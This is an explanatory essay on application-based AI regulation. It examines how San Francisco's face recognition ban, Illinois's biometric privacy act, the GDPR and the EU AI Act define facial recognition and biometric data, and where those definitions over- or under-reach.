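# Regulating AI by application: how laws define uses such as facial recognition, and what the definitions miss

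## What an application-based definition is made of

Regulating artificial intelligence (AI) by application means writing rules for particular uses, such as facial recognition or the screening of job applicants, instead of for AI as a whole. Facial recognition software compares faces to identify people or confirm their identity. San Francisco banned its own departments from using it in 2019. Other American cities and Maine have also limited its use, and the European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, restricts police use of live facial recognition in public places.

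These laws use application-based definitions, which set a law's scope by what people use a system for, regardless of how engineers built it or what else it can do. This lets a legislature that is worried about police scanning crowds regulate that use without also regulating chess programs. But a few words in the definition decide which systems a ban covers, so the ban may miss a system that does much the same thing in a different way and still cover a harmless one.

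Every law needs to state its scope, which Jonas Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, divides into four parts: what the law regulates, whom, where and from when. The paper deals with the "what", which lawyers call material scope. A clause such as "this regulation applies to AI" sets the material scope, and a definition elsewhere in the law ("AI means...") specifies what counts as AI.

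### Why "AI" makes a poor scope term

A law that applies to all "AI systems" would cover programs that play games, write text, predict the shapes of proteins and diagnose eye disease, and a regulator has little reason to treat these alike. Defining AI by comparison with human intelligence brings in an old dispute over what intelligence is. A definition based on a machine's ability to achieve goals includes every game-playing program but leaves out systems a legislature ought to worry about, such as a self-driving car that does not achieve its goals because it cannot reliably recognise pedestrians.

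Bezerra, Brownlee and colleagues (2024), in *How VADER is your AI?*, tested official definitions against examples of AI techniques, ordinary software, and engineering unrelated to computing. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, defined an AI system in 2019 as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments. That definition also fits a thermostat and the governor of a steam engine, a mechanical device that holds the engine's speed steady. The OECD's 2023 revision did not fix this. The group also rated four laws and bills. It found that the EU's AI Act needed revision, and it rated the American, British and Brazilian texts a "critical risk", meaning that their wording is likely to cover things that are not AI. The American bill, the Algorithmic Accountability Act, covers any computation whose result serves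 as a basis for a decision, and excludes only "passive computing infrastructure".

As a remedy, Bezerra and colleagues propose a list of techniques that only AI systems use. This is hard to reconcile with their own requirement that a definition should not name technologies that may become obsolete.

Courts often interpret vague words, but Schuett argues that some words are vaguer than others and "AI" is extremely vague. Schuett adds that leaving the term to judges changes who must define it without making it easier to define, though lawyers from common-law countries may accept this because they are used to judge-made definitions. Relying on courts seems a poor solution for a ban, because a city department has to know whether a purchase is lawful before it buys, and a court's answer comes years later.

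The AI Act defines AI but still relies on a list of high-risk uses. Schuett, in a version of the paper revised after the European Commission published its proposal in 2021, calls the proposal's definition an "empty shell". The proposal's scope depended mainly on two annexes, one listing techniques and the other listing high-risk uses. The final Act dropped the list of techniques and kept the list of uses.

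### Technique, application or capability

Schuett instead proposes starting from the risk that a law is meant to reduce and defining whatever causes it. The cause may be how a system is made (a technical approach, such as reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward), what it is used for (an application, such as facial recognition) or what it can do (a capability, such as moving physical objects).

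To compare these, Schuett draws up six requirements for a legal definition. It must not be over-inclusive, meaning that it covers cases the law's aim does not call for. In EU law, this requirement follows from the principle of proportionality. It must not be under-inclusive, meaning that it omits cases the aim does call for, or the law will be ineffective. It must also be precise and understandable. In the United States, a statute so vague that people "must necessarily guess at its meaning" violates due process, and the EU principle of legal certainty has a similar effect. The last two requirements rest on good legislative practice, which is a weaker basis. People should be able to apply the definition easily, using information they already have, and it should still work when technology changes.

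| Does the definition meet the requirement? | "AI" | Technical approach | Application | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not over-inclusive | No | No | Yes | No |
| Not under-inclusive | No | No | No | No |
| Precise | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Understandable | Debatable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Practicable | Debatable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Flexible | Yes | Unknown | Debatable | Yes |

Schuett acknowledges that his scores are subjective and that yes-or-no answers are a simplification. Definitions based on applications score well, and they are the only ones he judges not to be over-inclusive. He reasons that a legislature often wants to reduce the risks of one particular use, and that naming that use targets those risks directly.

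Schuett judges application-based definitions to be under-inclusive because systems in the same setting can pose different risks, depending largely on the technique. But that is a reason to expect a definition to cover too much. A better reason to call them under-inclusive is that the harm can also come through a use the definition doesn't name. Bruce Schneier's *We're Banning Facial Recognition. We're Missing the Point* (2020) argues that banning one method is not enough, because companies and governments can already use other data to identify people consistently over time. Schneier wants the debate to cover "all the technologies of identification, correlation and discrimination".

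Flexibility is rated "debatable" because new applications will almost certainly emerge. A list of named uses leaves out those its drafters overlooked, and after a few years it also leaves out those that did not exist when it was written.

Schuett advises combining elements, and the paper's sample clause applies to facial recognition systems "for law enforcement purposes based on supervised learning" (training on labelled examples). Each added condition excludes cases that need no regulation, but a system must then meet every condition to be covered. Although the people scanned would notice no difference, the clause would not cover police face-matching software that had learned from unlabelled pictures.

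### How face recognition works

Legal definitions in this field often depend on how far a system goes through a fixed series of steps.

The software starts with detection, which determines whether an image contains a face, and where. In the next step, alignment, the software locates landmarks, which are points marking features such as the eyes, nose and lips, and uses them to rotate and scale the face into a standard position. *Regulating Facial Processing Technologies* (Yew and Xiang, 2022) describes landmark sets ranging from five points to more than 90. A neural network then converts the aligned image into a face template, a list of numbers used to compare faces. The network is trained to produce similar templates for two pictures of the same person, even when the head has turned, and dissimilar templates for different people.

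The program then computes a score for how similar two templates are, and a threshold determines whether the score counts as a match. Whoever runs the system can usually change the threshold. Lowering it produces more false matches but misses fewer true ones. A person's name comes from the record attached to the stored template, since neither the template nor the score contains it.

In verification, the software checks that a person is who they claim to be by comparing their data with one record. A phone does this when it unlocks for its owner's face. In identification, the software compares one person's data with many records to find out who the person is. Each comparison works the same way, but identification makes many of them, so it has more chances to produce a false match. Suppose a system wrongly matches two strangers once in 100,000 comparisons. In verification, an impostor has a one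 in 100,000 chance of getting through. If police search a database of 500,000 faces for someone who is not in it, they should expect about five false matches, and the chance of at least one is above 99% if the comparisons are independent. Many search tools also return a ranked list of candidates and leave the choice to an officer.

Some systems stop after an early step or go on to a different task. A camera that counts visitors needs only detection. Face analysis estimates things such as age, sex or emotion and need not compare templates. Yew and Xiang distinguish detection, analysis and recognition, and call all three "facial processing technologies". In practice, a system can easily move from one category to another, because the landmarks used for alignment can also be used to infer emotion. Companies sued under an Illinois privacy law have argued about whether landmarks identify anyone.

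### San Francisco's definition, taken apart

San Francisco's Board of Supervisors approved a ban on city use of facial recognition on 14 May 2019, the first by any American city, according to the Los Angeles Times' *San Francisco bans city use of facial recognition technology tools* (2019). The amended ordinance, the Board's *Acquisition of Surveillance Technology* (2019), took effect on 15 July. It defines face recognition technology as an "automated or semi-automated process that assists in identifying or verifying an individual" from "an individual's face". A separate clause makes it unlawful for any city department to "obtain, retain, access, or use" the technology or information obtained from it.

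The data element is the face, so software that recognises people by their walk or voice is outside the ban. The drafters clearly had such software in mind, because the ordinance's second, much wider definition, of "surveillance technology", lists gait and voice recognition along with licence-plate readers, body cameras and devices that imitate mobile phone masts. Departments may use these once the Board has approved a written policy. The dividing line looks a little arbitrary given the ordinance's history, because the Los Angeles Times traces the reform to an error by a licence-plate reader, which the ban doesn't cover. In 2014 the reader wrongly flagged Denise Green's car as stolen, and six officers forced her to her knees at gunpoint. The city spent $500,000 settling the lawsuits.

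The operation in San Francisco's definition, "identifying or verifying", covers both one-to-many searches and one-to-one checks. It excludes detection and analysis, so software that guesses a passer-by's age or mood is not face recognition there. The definition of facial recognition that Schuett recommends, taken from a 2012 opinion of the EU's data protection authorities, adds "categorisation" to the other two operations, so it could include age estimation.

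The definition covers partly automated identification because it includes the words "semi-automated" and "assists in". It therefore applies to an officer who picks a suspect from a list ranked by software, but not to one who compares two photographs by eye. Without those words, a department could answer any complaint by pointing out that a human made the identification. The definition also sets no level of accuracy and mentions no threshold, so it covers accurate and inaccurate systems alike.

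The ban applies to any "City Department", which means any city official, board, commission or other entity. It does not apply to shops, landlords, or state and federal agencies, which may run their own face searches. But under the 2019 wording, city police could not ask an outsider for a match and then use it, because the ban also covered information obtained from the technology. The District Attorney and the Sheriff are exempt while investigating or prosecuting if they certify in writing that they need a particular technology. They must also either explain how the ordinance would obstruct their work or declare that giving the explanation would obstruct it. The ban also excludes federally regulated sites at the airport and port.

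A department also commits no violation if it receives face recognition results by accident, provided it did not ask for them and logs the event in its annual report. The draft of the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Acquisition of Surveillance Technology* that Supervisor Aaron Peskin introduced had the same definition but lacked both this exception and the one for the airport and port. In the code that the City and County of San Francisco now publishes, the definition still has its 2019 wording, and only the exceptions have changed. Proposition E, which voters approved in March 2024, exempted police drones and public safety cameras from the chapter on certain conditions. Whether that lifts the face recognition ban for drones is arguable, because the ban applies "notwithstanding" the rest of the chapter.

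The ban applies only if a case satisfies every one of these elements. San Francisco's definition leaves out purpose, place and time, which other laws use. It applies whether or not the software is used for surveillance, the person is in the street, or the images are live. This makes it hard to argue that a use falls outside the ban, but it also caused problems within months.

### The phones

City employees carried iPhones with Face ID, which compares the face in front of the phone with a template stored on the device. This is verification, so the phones contained face recognition technology. Switching the feature off did not solve the problem, because the ordinance barred departments from obtaining or retaining the technology as well as using it. Smart Cities Dive, a trade news site, reported in December 2019 that the city noticed the problem only after passing the ban, during a review of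 its surveillance technology, and that there was little risk of anyone using the phones for surveillance.

The drafters excluded telephones in common office use and "personal communication devices" from the wider definition of surveillance technology. This exclusion did not carry over to the face recognition ban, because the ban has its own definition and overrides the rest of the chapter.

The word "retain" in San Francisco's ban served a purpose, because a ban on use alone would have let the police keep a face-search system they had stopped using. Engadget's *San Francisco loosens facial recognition ban to allow newer iPhones* (2019) recounts that the police began a 90-day trial of face searches on mugshots in January 2019, switched off access when the trial ended, and dismantled the servers only once the ban took effect. The same word also brought the newer iPhones under the ban.

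The Board's repair was a second ordinance, the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Acquisition, Retention, and Use of Surveillance Technology* (2019). It passed 11 to 0 on first reading on 10 December and again on 17 December, five months after the ban took effect, and came into force on 20 January 2020. A department may now possess face recognition technology if four things are true:

- The technology is "a stock, manufacturer-installed capability", and the product's other functions are necessary for essential city work.
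- The department did not acquire the product for its face recognition.
- Nobody can delete the function.
- The department does not use it.

Before buying such a product, the city must also record in writing that no version without face recognition is available. The amendment further narrowed the ban to technology on "City-issued" software, products and devices. The same limit now applies to the ban on using information obtained from the technology, so the wording no longer plainly covers a match that an outsider ran on its own equipment.

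The definition stayed as it was, and an employee may carry the phone but has to unlock it with a passcode. Whether the ban is still over-inclusive depends on its aim, and legislators can have more than one. The Board's stated concern was people's ability to live free of "continuous government monitoring". Judged against that, the ban is surely over-inclusive, since an employee unlocking a phone monitors nobody. Lee Hepner, an aide to Peskin, gave Smart Cities Dive a different aim, which was to signal to manufacturers that the city would buy devices without face recognition if they made them. On that view, the inconvenience to employees is partly intended.

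The Board could instead have struck "or verifying" from the definition. That would have exempted the phones, but also every other one-to-one check, including one in which a city office refused a benefit because an applicant's face did not match a photograph on file. An exception exempts fewer uses, but Techdirt's *San Francisco Amends Facial Recognition Ban* (2019), which applauded the ban, warned that what counts as "necessary" can expand after a mass tragedy or a rise in violent crime.

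The episode also counts against Schuett's "yes" on whether application-based definitions avoid being over-inclusive. That score is plausible when a definition includes a purpose, as Schuett's sample clause does with "law enforcement". San Francisco's definition named an operation but no purpose, so it also covered an innocent everyday use of that operation.

The wider definition of surveillance technology has had the same problem on a larger scale. It now exempts 17 types of technology, but the San Francisco Controller's Office still found in *The City Should Consider Risk-Based Monitoring of Surveillance Technology* (2025) that the city may be wasting resources by closely monitoring low-risk uses, because every technology goes through the same approval process. Meanwhile, 31 technologies that were already in use in 2019 had no approved policy, and 22 of them belonged to the police. The auditors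 pointed to San Jose, which requires a council vote only for high-risk uses. Bultman (2026) reported in *Provision in Megabill Could Lead to More Surveillance in SF* that in July 2026 San Francisco's Board was preparing to consider a bill with a provision that would reduce oversight of surveillance technology.

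## Which data the law names: photographs, face geometry and biometric data

San Francisco's ban describes its data only as "an individual's face", because the rest of the definition narrows the ban to identifying and verifying people. Privacy laws usually attach duties to a kind of data, however it is used, so their scope depends much more on how they describe that data. American courts have argued most about the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 (BIPA), which lets people sue companies that collect certain bodily measurements without written consent. The European Union has two definitions of biometric data, one in its general privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and one in the AI Act.

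### Three definitions

BIPA's definitions section, the Illinois General Assembly's *740 ILCS 14/10*, limits "biometric identifier" to a retina or iris scan, a fingerprint, a voiceprint, or a "scan of hand or face geometry". Software that recognises people by their gait is outside the Act, however accurate it is, because gait isn't on the list. The section also expressly excludes other data, including photographs, demographic data, tattoo descriptions and "physical descriptions such as height, weight, hair color, or eye color". A program that searches video for a tall man with grey hair therefore uses data that the legislature deliberately left out.

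A second term, "biometric information", covers anything based on a biometric identifier and "used to identify an individual", unless it derives from an excluded item. The definition of "biometric identifier" does not mention identifying someone, and much of the later litigation is about whether that difference matters.

The list reflects legislators' concerns in 2008. *Identifiable to Whom?* (Ferrero, 2025) traces the Act to the bankruptcy of Pay By Touch, a company that let shoppers pay by fingerprint and held thousands of their prints. Legislators were worried about identity theft, because people cannot replace a stolen fingerprint as they can a stolen card number. They had little reason then to think about software that sorts holiday photographs.

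Article 4(14) of the GDPR defines biometric data without listing body parts. It covers personal data that result from "specific technical processing" of physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, which can include gait, and that "allow or confirm the unique identification" of a person. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law, adds that photographs count only when processed by technical means that allow unique identification. *Age Estimation Models Do Not Process Biometric Data* (Marshalkin, 2026) points out that the GDPR contains a further test, based on the user's purpose rather than on what the data make possible. The law's strictest rules, in Article 9, apply to biometric data only when they are processed "for the purpose of uniquely identifying" someone.

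The definition of biometric data in Article 3(34) of the AI Act repeats the opening of the GDPR's definition but omits the words about unique identification. The shorter definition suits the Act because the Act also regulates emotion recognition and the sorting of people into groups, and neither requires knowing who anyone is. The data must still be personal data, meaning that they relate to an identifiable person. Under a recital, the term should also be interpreted in the light of the GDPR's definition, which brings back some doubt about whether the data must allow unique identification.

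Going by the wording alone, and by the Illinois rulings so far, common cases come out roughly like this:

| Is it biometric data? | BIPA | GDPR, Article 4(14) | AI Act, Article 3(34) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photograph of a face | No | No | Probably not |
| Face template linked to a name | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Facial landmarks that place a filter on a face | Courts disagree | Only if they can identify someone | Probably |
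| Gait measurements that can identify someone | No | Yes | Yes |
| Hair colour that software reads from video | No | No | Arguable |

### Templates made from photographs

BIPA excludes photographs, yet face recognition nearly always starts from one. Google relied on this exclusion in *Rivera v. Google*. Lindabeth Rivera alleged that someone in Illinois had photographed her on a phone, that the phone had automatically uploaded the pictures to Google Photos, and that Google had made face templates from them. Google replied that BIPA covers only scans of a person who is physically present. Other companies were making the same argument at the time, according to Proskauer's *Court Refuses to Dismiss Biometric Privacy Action over Facial Recognition Technology* (2017).

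Judge Edmond Chang rejected the argument in February 2017. In the opinion, quoted by Courthouse News, he reasoned that advances in technology led Illinois to pass the Act, so the legislature was unlikely to have restricted it "by limiting how the measurements are taken". Later that year, another judge reached the same result in *Monroy v. Shutterfly*, a case against a photo-printing site. Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Face Scanning Lawsuit Against Shutterfly Survives Motion to Dismiss* notes the "obvious appeal" of the company's position, since the Act excludes both photographs and information derived from them. But the judge found that this reading would limit "scan of face geometry" to scans made in person.

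A 2016 draft amendment in the Illinois General Assembly could have helped the companies. It would have excluded "physical or digital photographs" and declared that this had always been the law. The exclusion in the current Act still reads only "photographs".

These rulings kept a 2008 list usable for technology its drafters had not seen, which is some evidence against the worry that naming things precisely makes a law go out of date. They also put the legal boundary in an odd place, between a picture and the measurements taken from it. A company can assemble a million identifiable faces without asking anyone, and its duties under BIPA begin when software measures them. IBM's Diversity in Faces dataset, for example, contained a million faces from the photo-sharing site Flickr, with measurements of each. Yew and Xiang report that the people who sued IBM complained about the mass distribution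 of their pictures as well as the measurements, and that the court concentrated on the measurements. In a case against Clearview AI, which sells searches of faces it has gathered from the web, the judge likewise observed that BIPA doesn't stop the company from collecting or republishing public photographs.

### Faces that software groups without naming

Apple's Photos app groups pictures of the same face into an album, and the user may add a name. In *Hazlitt v. Apple*, Apple argued that a program that only groups faces does not identify anyone, and that Apple did not possess data stored on its customers' phones.

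A federal court in southern Illinois rejected both arguments at an early stage, when judges assume the alleged facts are true. In 2020 it rejected as "too narrow" a reading of "identifier" that excluded data that do not identify an actual person. In 2021 it accepted that Apple might possess the data, because users allegedly could neither delete them nor turn the feature off. After the two sides exchanged evidence, the plaintiffs changed their case to allege that the information had gone to Apple's servers, according to *G.T. v. Samsung Electronics America* (2024), a ruling on a similar app.

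The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, took a different view of identification in *Zellmer v. Meta* in June 2024. Clayton Zellmer had no Facebook account, but his friends had uploaded pictures of him. Facebook's Tag Suggestions feature found each face in a picture, aligned it and converted it into a "face signature", a string of numbers that existed for a fraction of a second. Zellmer argued that this was a scan of face geometry, which the law lists as a "biometric identifier", and that the definition of that term doesn't require the scan to be able to identify anyone.

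The judges answered that being on the list is necessary but not sufficient. In ordinary English, an identifier is "one that identifies", so a scan that cannot identify a person is not covered. They relied on *Bond v. United States*, in which the Supreme Court refused to treat common household chemicals as a "chemical weapon" even though they fit the statutory definition. Zellmer had evidence that the signatures could predict age and gender, but neither singles out one person, and the system had once matched Zellmer to a woman. MediaPost's *Court Sides With Meta In Biometric Privacy Battle Over 'Face Signatures'* quotes the judges as reaching their conclusion "on the record before us", so better evidence could produce a different result in another case.

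Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Facebook Defeats BIPA Face-Scanning Lawsuit* (2024) objects that data that "identify" someone differ from data that "can be used to identify" someone, and that companies combine datasets all the time. Facebook could combine a face signature with a friend's caption on the picture. The objection seems right about the technology, since neither a face template nor a fingerprint contains a name. If data had to identify a person unaided, almost nothing on the law's list would qualify.

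The ruling makes more sense as a finding about Facebook's records. Zellmer had no account, so Facebook had no named template to compare his signature with. But then whether a signature is biometric data depends on whether the person has an account, even for two people in the same photograph.

### Who has to be able to identify the person

Lower courts have gone further than *Zellmer* by requiring that the company collecting the data be able to identify the person itself, which, as Ferrero notes, the Ninth Circuit never said. Whether a claim meets this requirement can depend on small facts. Customers who sued the pharmacy chain CVS over its passport-photo system lost at first because they had not alleged that CVS could connect the scans with their names. The judge let the case proceed after they amended their complaint to say that they had typed their names, email addresses and phone numbers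 into a terminal in the shop before the scan. Usernames and passwords were enough at the same stage of *Hartman v. Meta*, a dispute over face filters.

Ferrero objects that this leaves out strangers, who give a company no other information about themselves. A firm could scan millions of passers-by, then pass the scans to a data broker able to name them, and have no obligations under BIPA. Ferrero would still require that data be able to single out one person, but would cover the data if anyone could use them to do so. This is close to the GDPR's word "allow". It would still leave out some uses that people dislike. Ferrero thinks it would probably exclude a camera in a lorry that checks whether the driver's eyes are closed, because the camera detects behaviour and does not record what is distinctive about the face.

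One weakness of the proposal is its account of *Zellmer*. Ferrero defends the outcome partly by arguing that a face signature is an abstract string of numbers that reveals nothing about the shape of a face. But modern face templates, including those that police use to search mugshots, are also abstract strings of numbers. A court that followed this reasoning would exclude most current face recognition from a law that names "face geometry".

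In the Samsung case, Judge Lindsay Jenkins followed *Zellmer* in July 2024. Samsung's Gallery app made templates and grouped pictures of the same face, but only the phone's owner could add a name, so the templates identified nobody. The judge also found that the plaintiffs had not shown that Samsung controlled the data, which was a separate reason to dismiss the claim.

The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois, upheld the dismissal on 7 August 2026 for that separate reason alone. In *G.T. v. Samsung Electronics America* (2026), the judges held that "possess", "collect", "capture" and "obtain" all require some control over the data, and that supplying a phone and an app does not give the maker control over what they produce. The judges compared Samsung to a company that sells a camera lucida, a prism that helps people draw portraits. The company doesn't hold the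 drawings, even though an artist may use the prism to capture a sitter's features. Nobody had alleged that the templates left the phones or that Samsung could open them.

The judges declined to follow *Hazlitt* and preferred an Illinois appellate decision about Apple's fingerprint and face unlocking. They assumed "without deciding" that face templates are biometric identifiers, so they neither adopted nor rejected the Ninth Circuit's reading.

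The 2026 ruling changes what counts as good design under the Act. Engineers tend to regard processing on the device as protective, but Yew and Xiang took *Hazlitt* as a sign that judges cared more about whether users could refuse. Now a company in Illinois can keep a feature that users cannot switch off, provided the data stay on the phone and out of the company's reach. Mayer Brown's *Seventh Circuit Holds That BIPA Does Not Reach Biometric Data* (2026), a law firm's advice to businesses, recommends designs of this kind, though it adds that letting users disable the feature lowers the risk further. The result is sensible for Pay By Touch's problem, a central store of prints that thieves or creditors might get hold of, but it does less for someone who simply objects to being measured.

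### The same scan in a clinic and in a shop

One of BIPA's exclusions depends on purpose. The Act leaves out information "captured from a patient in a health care setting" and information collected for "health care treatment, payment, or operations" under the federal medical privacy law. In *Mosby v. Ingalls Memorial Hospital* (2023), nurses complained that they had to scan their fingerprints to get medicines. The Illinois Supreme Court held that the second part of the exclusion isn't limited to patients, so the exclusion covered the nurses' fingerprints. Ferrero cites an estimate that a tenth of the Illinois workforce lost protection as a result.

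Sellers of glasses have tried to use the same exclusion for "virtual try-on" tools, which show a shopper's face wearing different frames. Gunnar Optiks, which sells glasses for eye strain, ran one that scanned the face through the shopper's camera and transmitted the measurements. The Seventh Circuit revived a lawsuit against the company on 10 July 2026 because the company had not shown that the scans fell within the exclusion, according to AHLA's *Seventh Circuit Vacates Dismissal of Biometric Privacy Suit Against Eyewear Retailer* (2026). Quarles' *Seventh Circuit Narrows BIPA Healthcare Exemption* mentions that Gunnar did not dispute that facial geometry is a biometric identifier. A company that relied on *Zellmer* might have disputed this, because a tool can fit frames to a face without identifying the person.

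### How blurring a face could break the law

Treating photographs and face measurements differently can work against privacy. Yew and Xiang give the example of ImageNet, a large collection of pictures for training software to recognise objects, which researchers re-released with the faces blurred. They first had to find the faces, using an Amazon tool that looks for eyes, noses and mouths and by default returns their positions. If those positions are a "scan of face geometry", a private company that did the same would need written consent under BIPA from everyone in the pictures before blurring them, but would need no consent under BIPA to publish them unblurred.

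Yew and Xiang present this as the law taken to an extreme, and *Zellmer* has since made it less likely. Where judges require data to be capable of identifying someone, a few points that merely locate a face should fall outside the Act. Some risk remains because the *Hartman* court accepted in September 2024, pending evidence, that an estimate of where the parts of a face lie is "intrinsically unique" and could plausibly identify the person.

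### Does estimating someone's age process biometric data?

Age checks on websites raise a similar difficulty under the GDPR. A program that guesses a visitor's age from a selfie isn't meant to recognise anyone, and it outputs only an age. To estimate the age, though, its neural network turns the face into lists of numbers, much as face recognition software does. These numbers last for milliseconds, and nobody has settled whether they "allow" unique identification while they exist.

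Marshalkin tried to answer this by experiment, taking 14 models, including age estimators, a face recognition system and general image software, and using the numbers from their internal layers as if they were face templates. To measure how well these numbers showed whether two photographs were of the same person, Marshalkin set the threshold so that one in 100 pairs showing different people would pass as a match, then counted how many pairs showing the same person failed.

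On the easiest set of pictures, the face recognition system missed 0.23% of the pairs that showed the same person, while the age estimators missed between 27% and 95%. When the two pictures were up to 30 years apart, the age estimators missed at least 96%. Marshalkin concludes that age estimators "cannot identify individuals" and so do not produce biometric data.

The figures support a narrower conclusion. At that threshold, a model with no information about identity would miss about 99% of genuine pairs. The best age estimator missed 27%, which is well above chance, although the paper describes all the age estimators as "at or near chance". Sumsub, the identity-checking company that employs Marshalkin, makes this estimator, as the paper discloses. At the stricter setting that American government standards require, one false match in 10,000, it missed 64% of genuine pairs on the easy pictures,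 when the standard recommends fewer than 5%. It would be useless at a border, but it still contains some information that could help to pick someone out.

In a second experiment, Marshalkin left the age estimators' internal numbers unchanged and trained a small extra component to read identity from them. The Sumsub model's misses on the easy pictures fell from 27% to 2%, again with one stranger in 100 accepted, though it still missed 67% of the pairs with a large age gap. Marshalkin argues that the estimator and the added component together form a new face recognition system. If the possibility of building such a system made data biometric, every photograph would be biometric data, which the GDPR's recital rules out. This argument about Article 4(14) is quite strong, provided that the numbers are discarded, because a company that stored them would be keeping data that could be used to make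 a recognition system.

Regulators have not agreed on whether face data are biometric when they are not used to identify anyone. According to Marshalkin, Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, concluded in 2022 that age estimation by the company Yoti did not involve the GDPR's specially protected data, because its purpose was not to identify anyone. The regulator expressly left open whether the process creates biometric data at all. But its 2024 guidance accepts that data may be biometric if they make identification possible, even when the user does not intend to identify anyone. The US Federal Trade Commission also counts data as biometric if it would be "reasonably possible to identify the person" from them. France's regulator avoided the question in July 2025 by declaring age-estimating cameras in tobacco shops "neither necessary nor proportionate",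 whatever the status of the data.

Yew and Xiang argue that being identifiable "should not be the only" sign of an intrusion, because landmarks that identify nobody can still reveal emotion or be used to guess race and gender. On that view, Marshalkin's tests measure the wrong thing. The tests may also be irrelevant under the AI Act, whose definition of biometric data has no identification test. One of the Act's recitals gives age as an example of how biometric categorisation may sort people. A model that fails every face-matching benchmark can still process biometric data in the Act's sense, unless courts rely on the recital about the GDPR's definition to apply the GDPR's identification test.

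### What the laws have achieved

BIPA provides for damages of $1,000 to $5,000 per violation, so companies take it seriously. Facebook paid $650 million in 2021 to settle claims over Tag Suggestions, and later deleted more than a billion face templates. TikTok paid $92 million to settle claims over its face filters and its sorting of users by demographic group, although it maintained that the facial landmarks it used were anonymous. Yew and Xiang point out that settlements like these are one reason the definition stayed unclear for so long, because companies paid before judges could rule on the technical questions.

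In a 2022 settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union, Clearview agreed to stop offering its face database to most private companies anywhere in the United States, and not to do business in Illinois, including with police forces, for five years. A federal judge approved a separate class settlement in March 2025. Clearview could not afford a large payment, so the people whose faces it had taken received a 23% stake in the company, then worth an estimated $51.75 million, which means they benefit if the company does well.

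Other companies withheld products or features from Illinois. Google disabled a feature there in 2018 that matched selfies with paintings, and did not offer familiar-face recognition on its home cameras. Sony does not sell its robot dog Aibo to customers in the state. Meta withdrew some face filters in Illinois and Texas in 2022. Yew and Xiang see this as a failing, because companies mostly withheld features instead of finding ways to offer them lawfully. I think that depends on the feature. Withholding a doorbell camera's recognition of visitors protects people whose face templates would otherwise be collected without the consent the Act requires, but withholding a cartoon filter protects hardly anyone.

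Illinois has since reduced the damages available under the Act. After its Supreme Court held in 2023 that every scan is a separate violation, the legislature amended the Act in August 2024 to allow only one recovery per person. On 1 April 2026, the Seventh Circuit decided in *Clay v. Union Pacific* that this limit also applies to cases that were pending when the Act was amended, according to Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Illinois’ Biometric Privacy Law Amendment Deemed Retroactive* (2026) reports that the difference for companies could be millions or even billions of dollars.

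Texas has obtained more money with almost the same list. Its 2009 statute covers a "record of hand or face geometry" where the Illinois Act uses "scan", and it applies to capture for a commercial purpose. Only the state's attorney general can sue, for up to $25,000 per violation, and none did until 2022. In July 2024, Meta agreed to pay $1.4 billion over Facebook's face tagging, more than twice the Illinois settlement for the same feature. In May 2025, Google agreed to pay $1.375 billion, but that sum also settled claims about location tracking and private browsing, so it's impossible to say how much was for faces and voices.

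The Texas legislature has since narrowed the statute based on how companies use the data. From January 2026, it exempts biometric identifiers that a company uses to develop or train an AI system, unless someone uses that system to identify a specific individual.

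## Which operation the law names: identifying, verifying, sorting and reading emotion

The Texas exemption for AI training ends once someone uses the system to identify a specific person, so it depends on what the software does and not only on what data it holds. The EU's AI Act relies on this kind of distinction much more heavily. Its definitions, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 3 Definitions* prints beside the recitals that explain them, divide biometric software into four operations:

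- Biometric identification, in Article 3(35), is the one-to-many search.
- Biometric verification, in Article 3(36), is the one-to-one check.
- Biometric categorisation, in Article 3(40), assigns people to categories such as age, hair colour or religion.
- Emotion recognition, in Article 3(39), identifies or infers emotions or intentions from biometric data.

One camera could supply the pictures for all four operations, but the Act treats them differently. It exempts verification from its biometric rules. It classes remote identification as "high-risk", which brings requirements such as human oversight, and police may not do it live in public places except for a few listed purposes. The Act bans sorting people by certain sensitive traits. It also bans reading emotions at work or in education, and classes it as high-risk elsewhere.

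Breaking one of the bans can cost a company €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. Amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 extended the deadlines for the high-risk duties, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*.

### Why the Act exempts verification

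According to Recital 17, verification probably has a minor impact on people's rights, whereas remote identification can process the data of many people who play no active part. This reasoning is convincing for unlocking a phone, but less so for some other exempt uses in the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), such as checking the identity of students in online exams, where a false rejection could prevent someone from gaining a qualification.

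A system loses the exemption if its provider intends it for both verification and identification, because Recital 15 exempts only systems whose "sole purpose" is verification. The draft gives the example of an airport gate that compares a traveller's face with their passport photograph. If the gate also searches a criminal database for that face, it becomes a remote identification system, even if the camera and matching software are unchanged. The ability to search a database doesn't by itself put a system on the high-risk list, because the list covers systems "intended to be used" for remote identification.

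The draft also exempts some one-to-many searches. A power plant may compare each face at its entrance with a database of everyone allowed in, and a stadium may check arriving fans against a blacklist. The fans are not claiming to be on the blacklist, so the stadium's check is identification in the ordinary sense. The draft excludes this check because fans step in front of the camera to get in, so it does not count the identification as remote.

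By the same reasoning, the draft exempts a scanner that checks people against a terrorism watchlist before they enter a fenced part of a city square, provided that they consciously face it. This is hard to reconcile with the draft's treatment of the airport gate, where the traveller also faces a sensor. Perhaps the difference is that the traveller takes part only in the passport check and not in the criminal search. But then people entering the square would have to be taking part in the watchlist search, and under the draft, informing them is not enough. If the final guidelines keep the example, police who want to search a crowd will have a reason to fence off the area so that the exemption applies.

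### Emotion recognition without the word "biometric"

Article 5(1)(f) bans AI systems used "to infer emotions of a natural person" at work or in education institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. It doesn't mention biometric data or use the defined term "emotion recognition system". Read alone, it would cover a program that searches employees' emails for signs of resentment.

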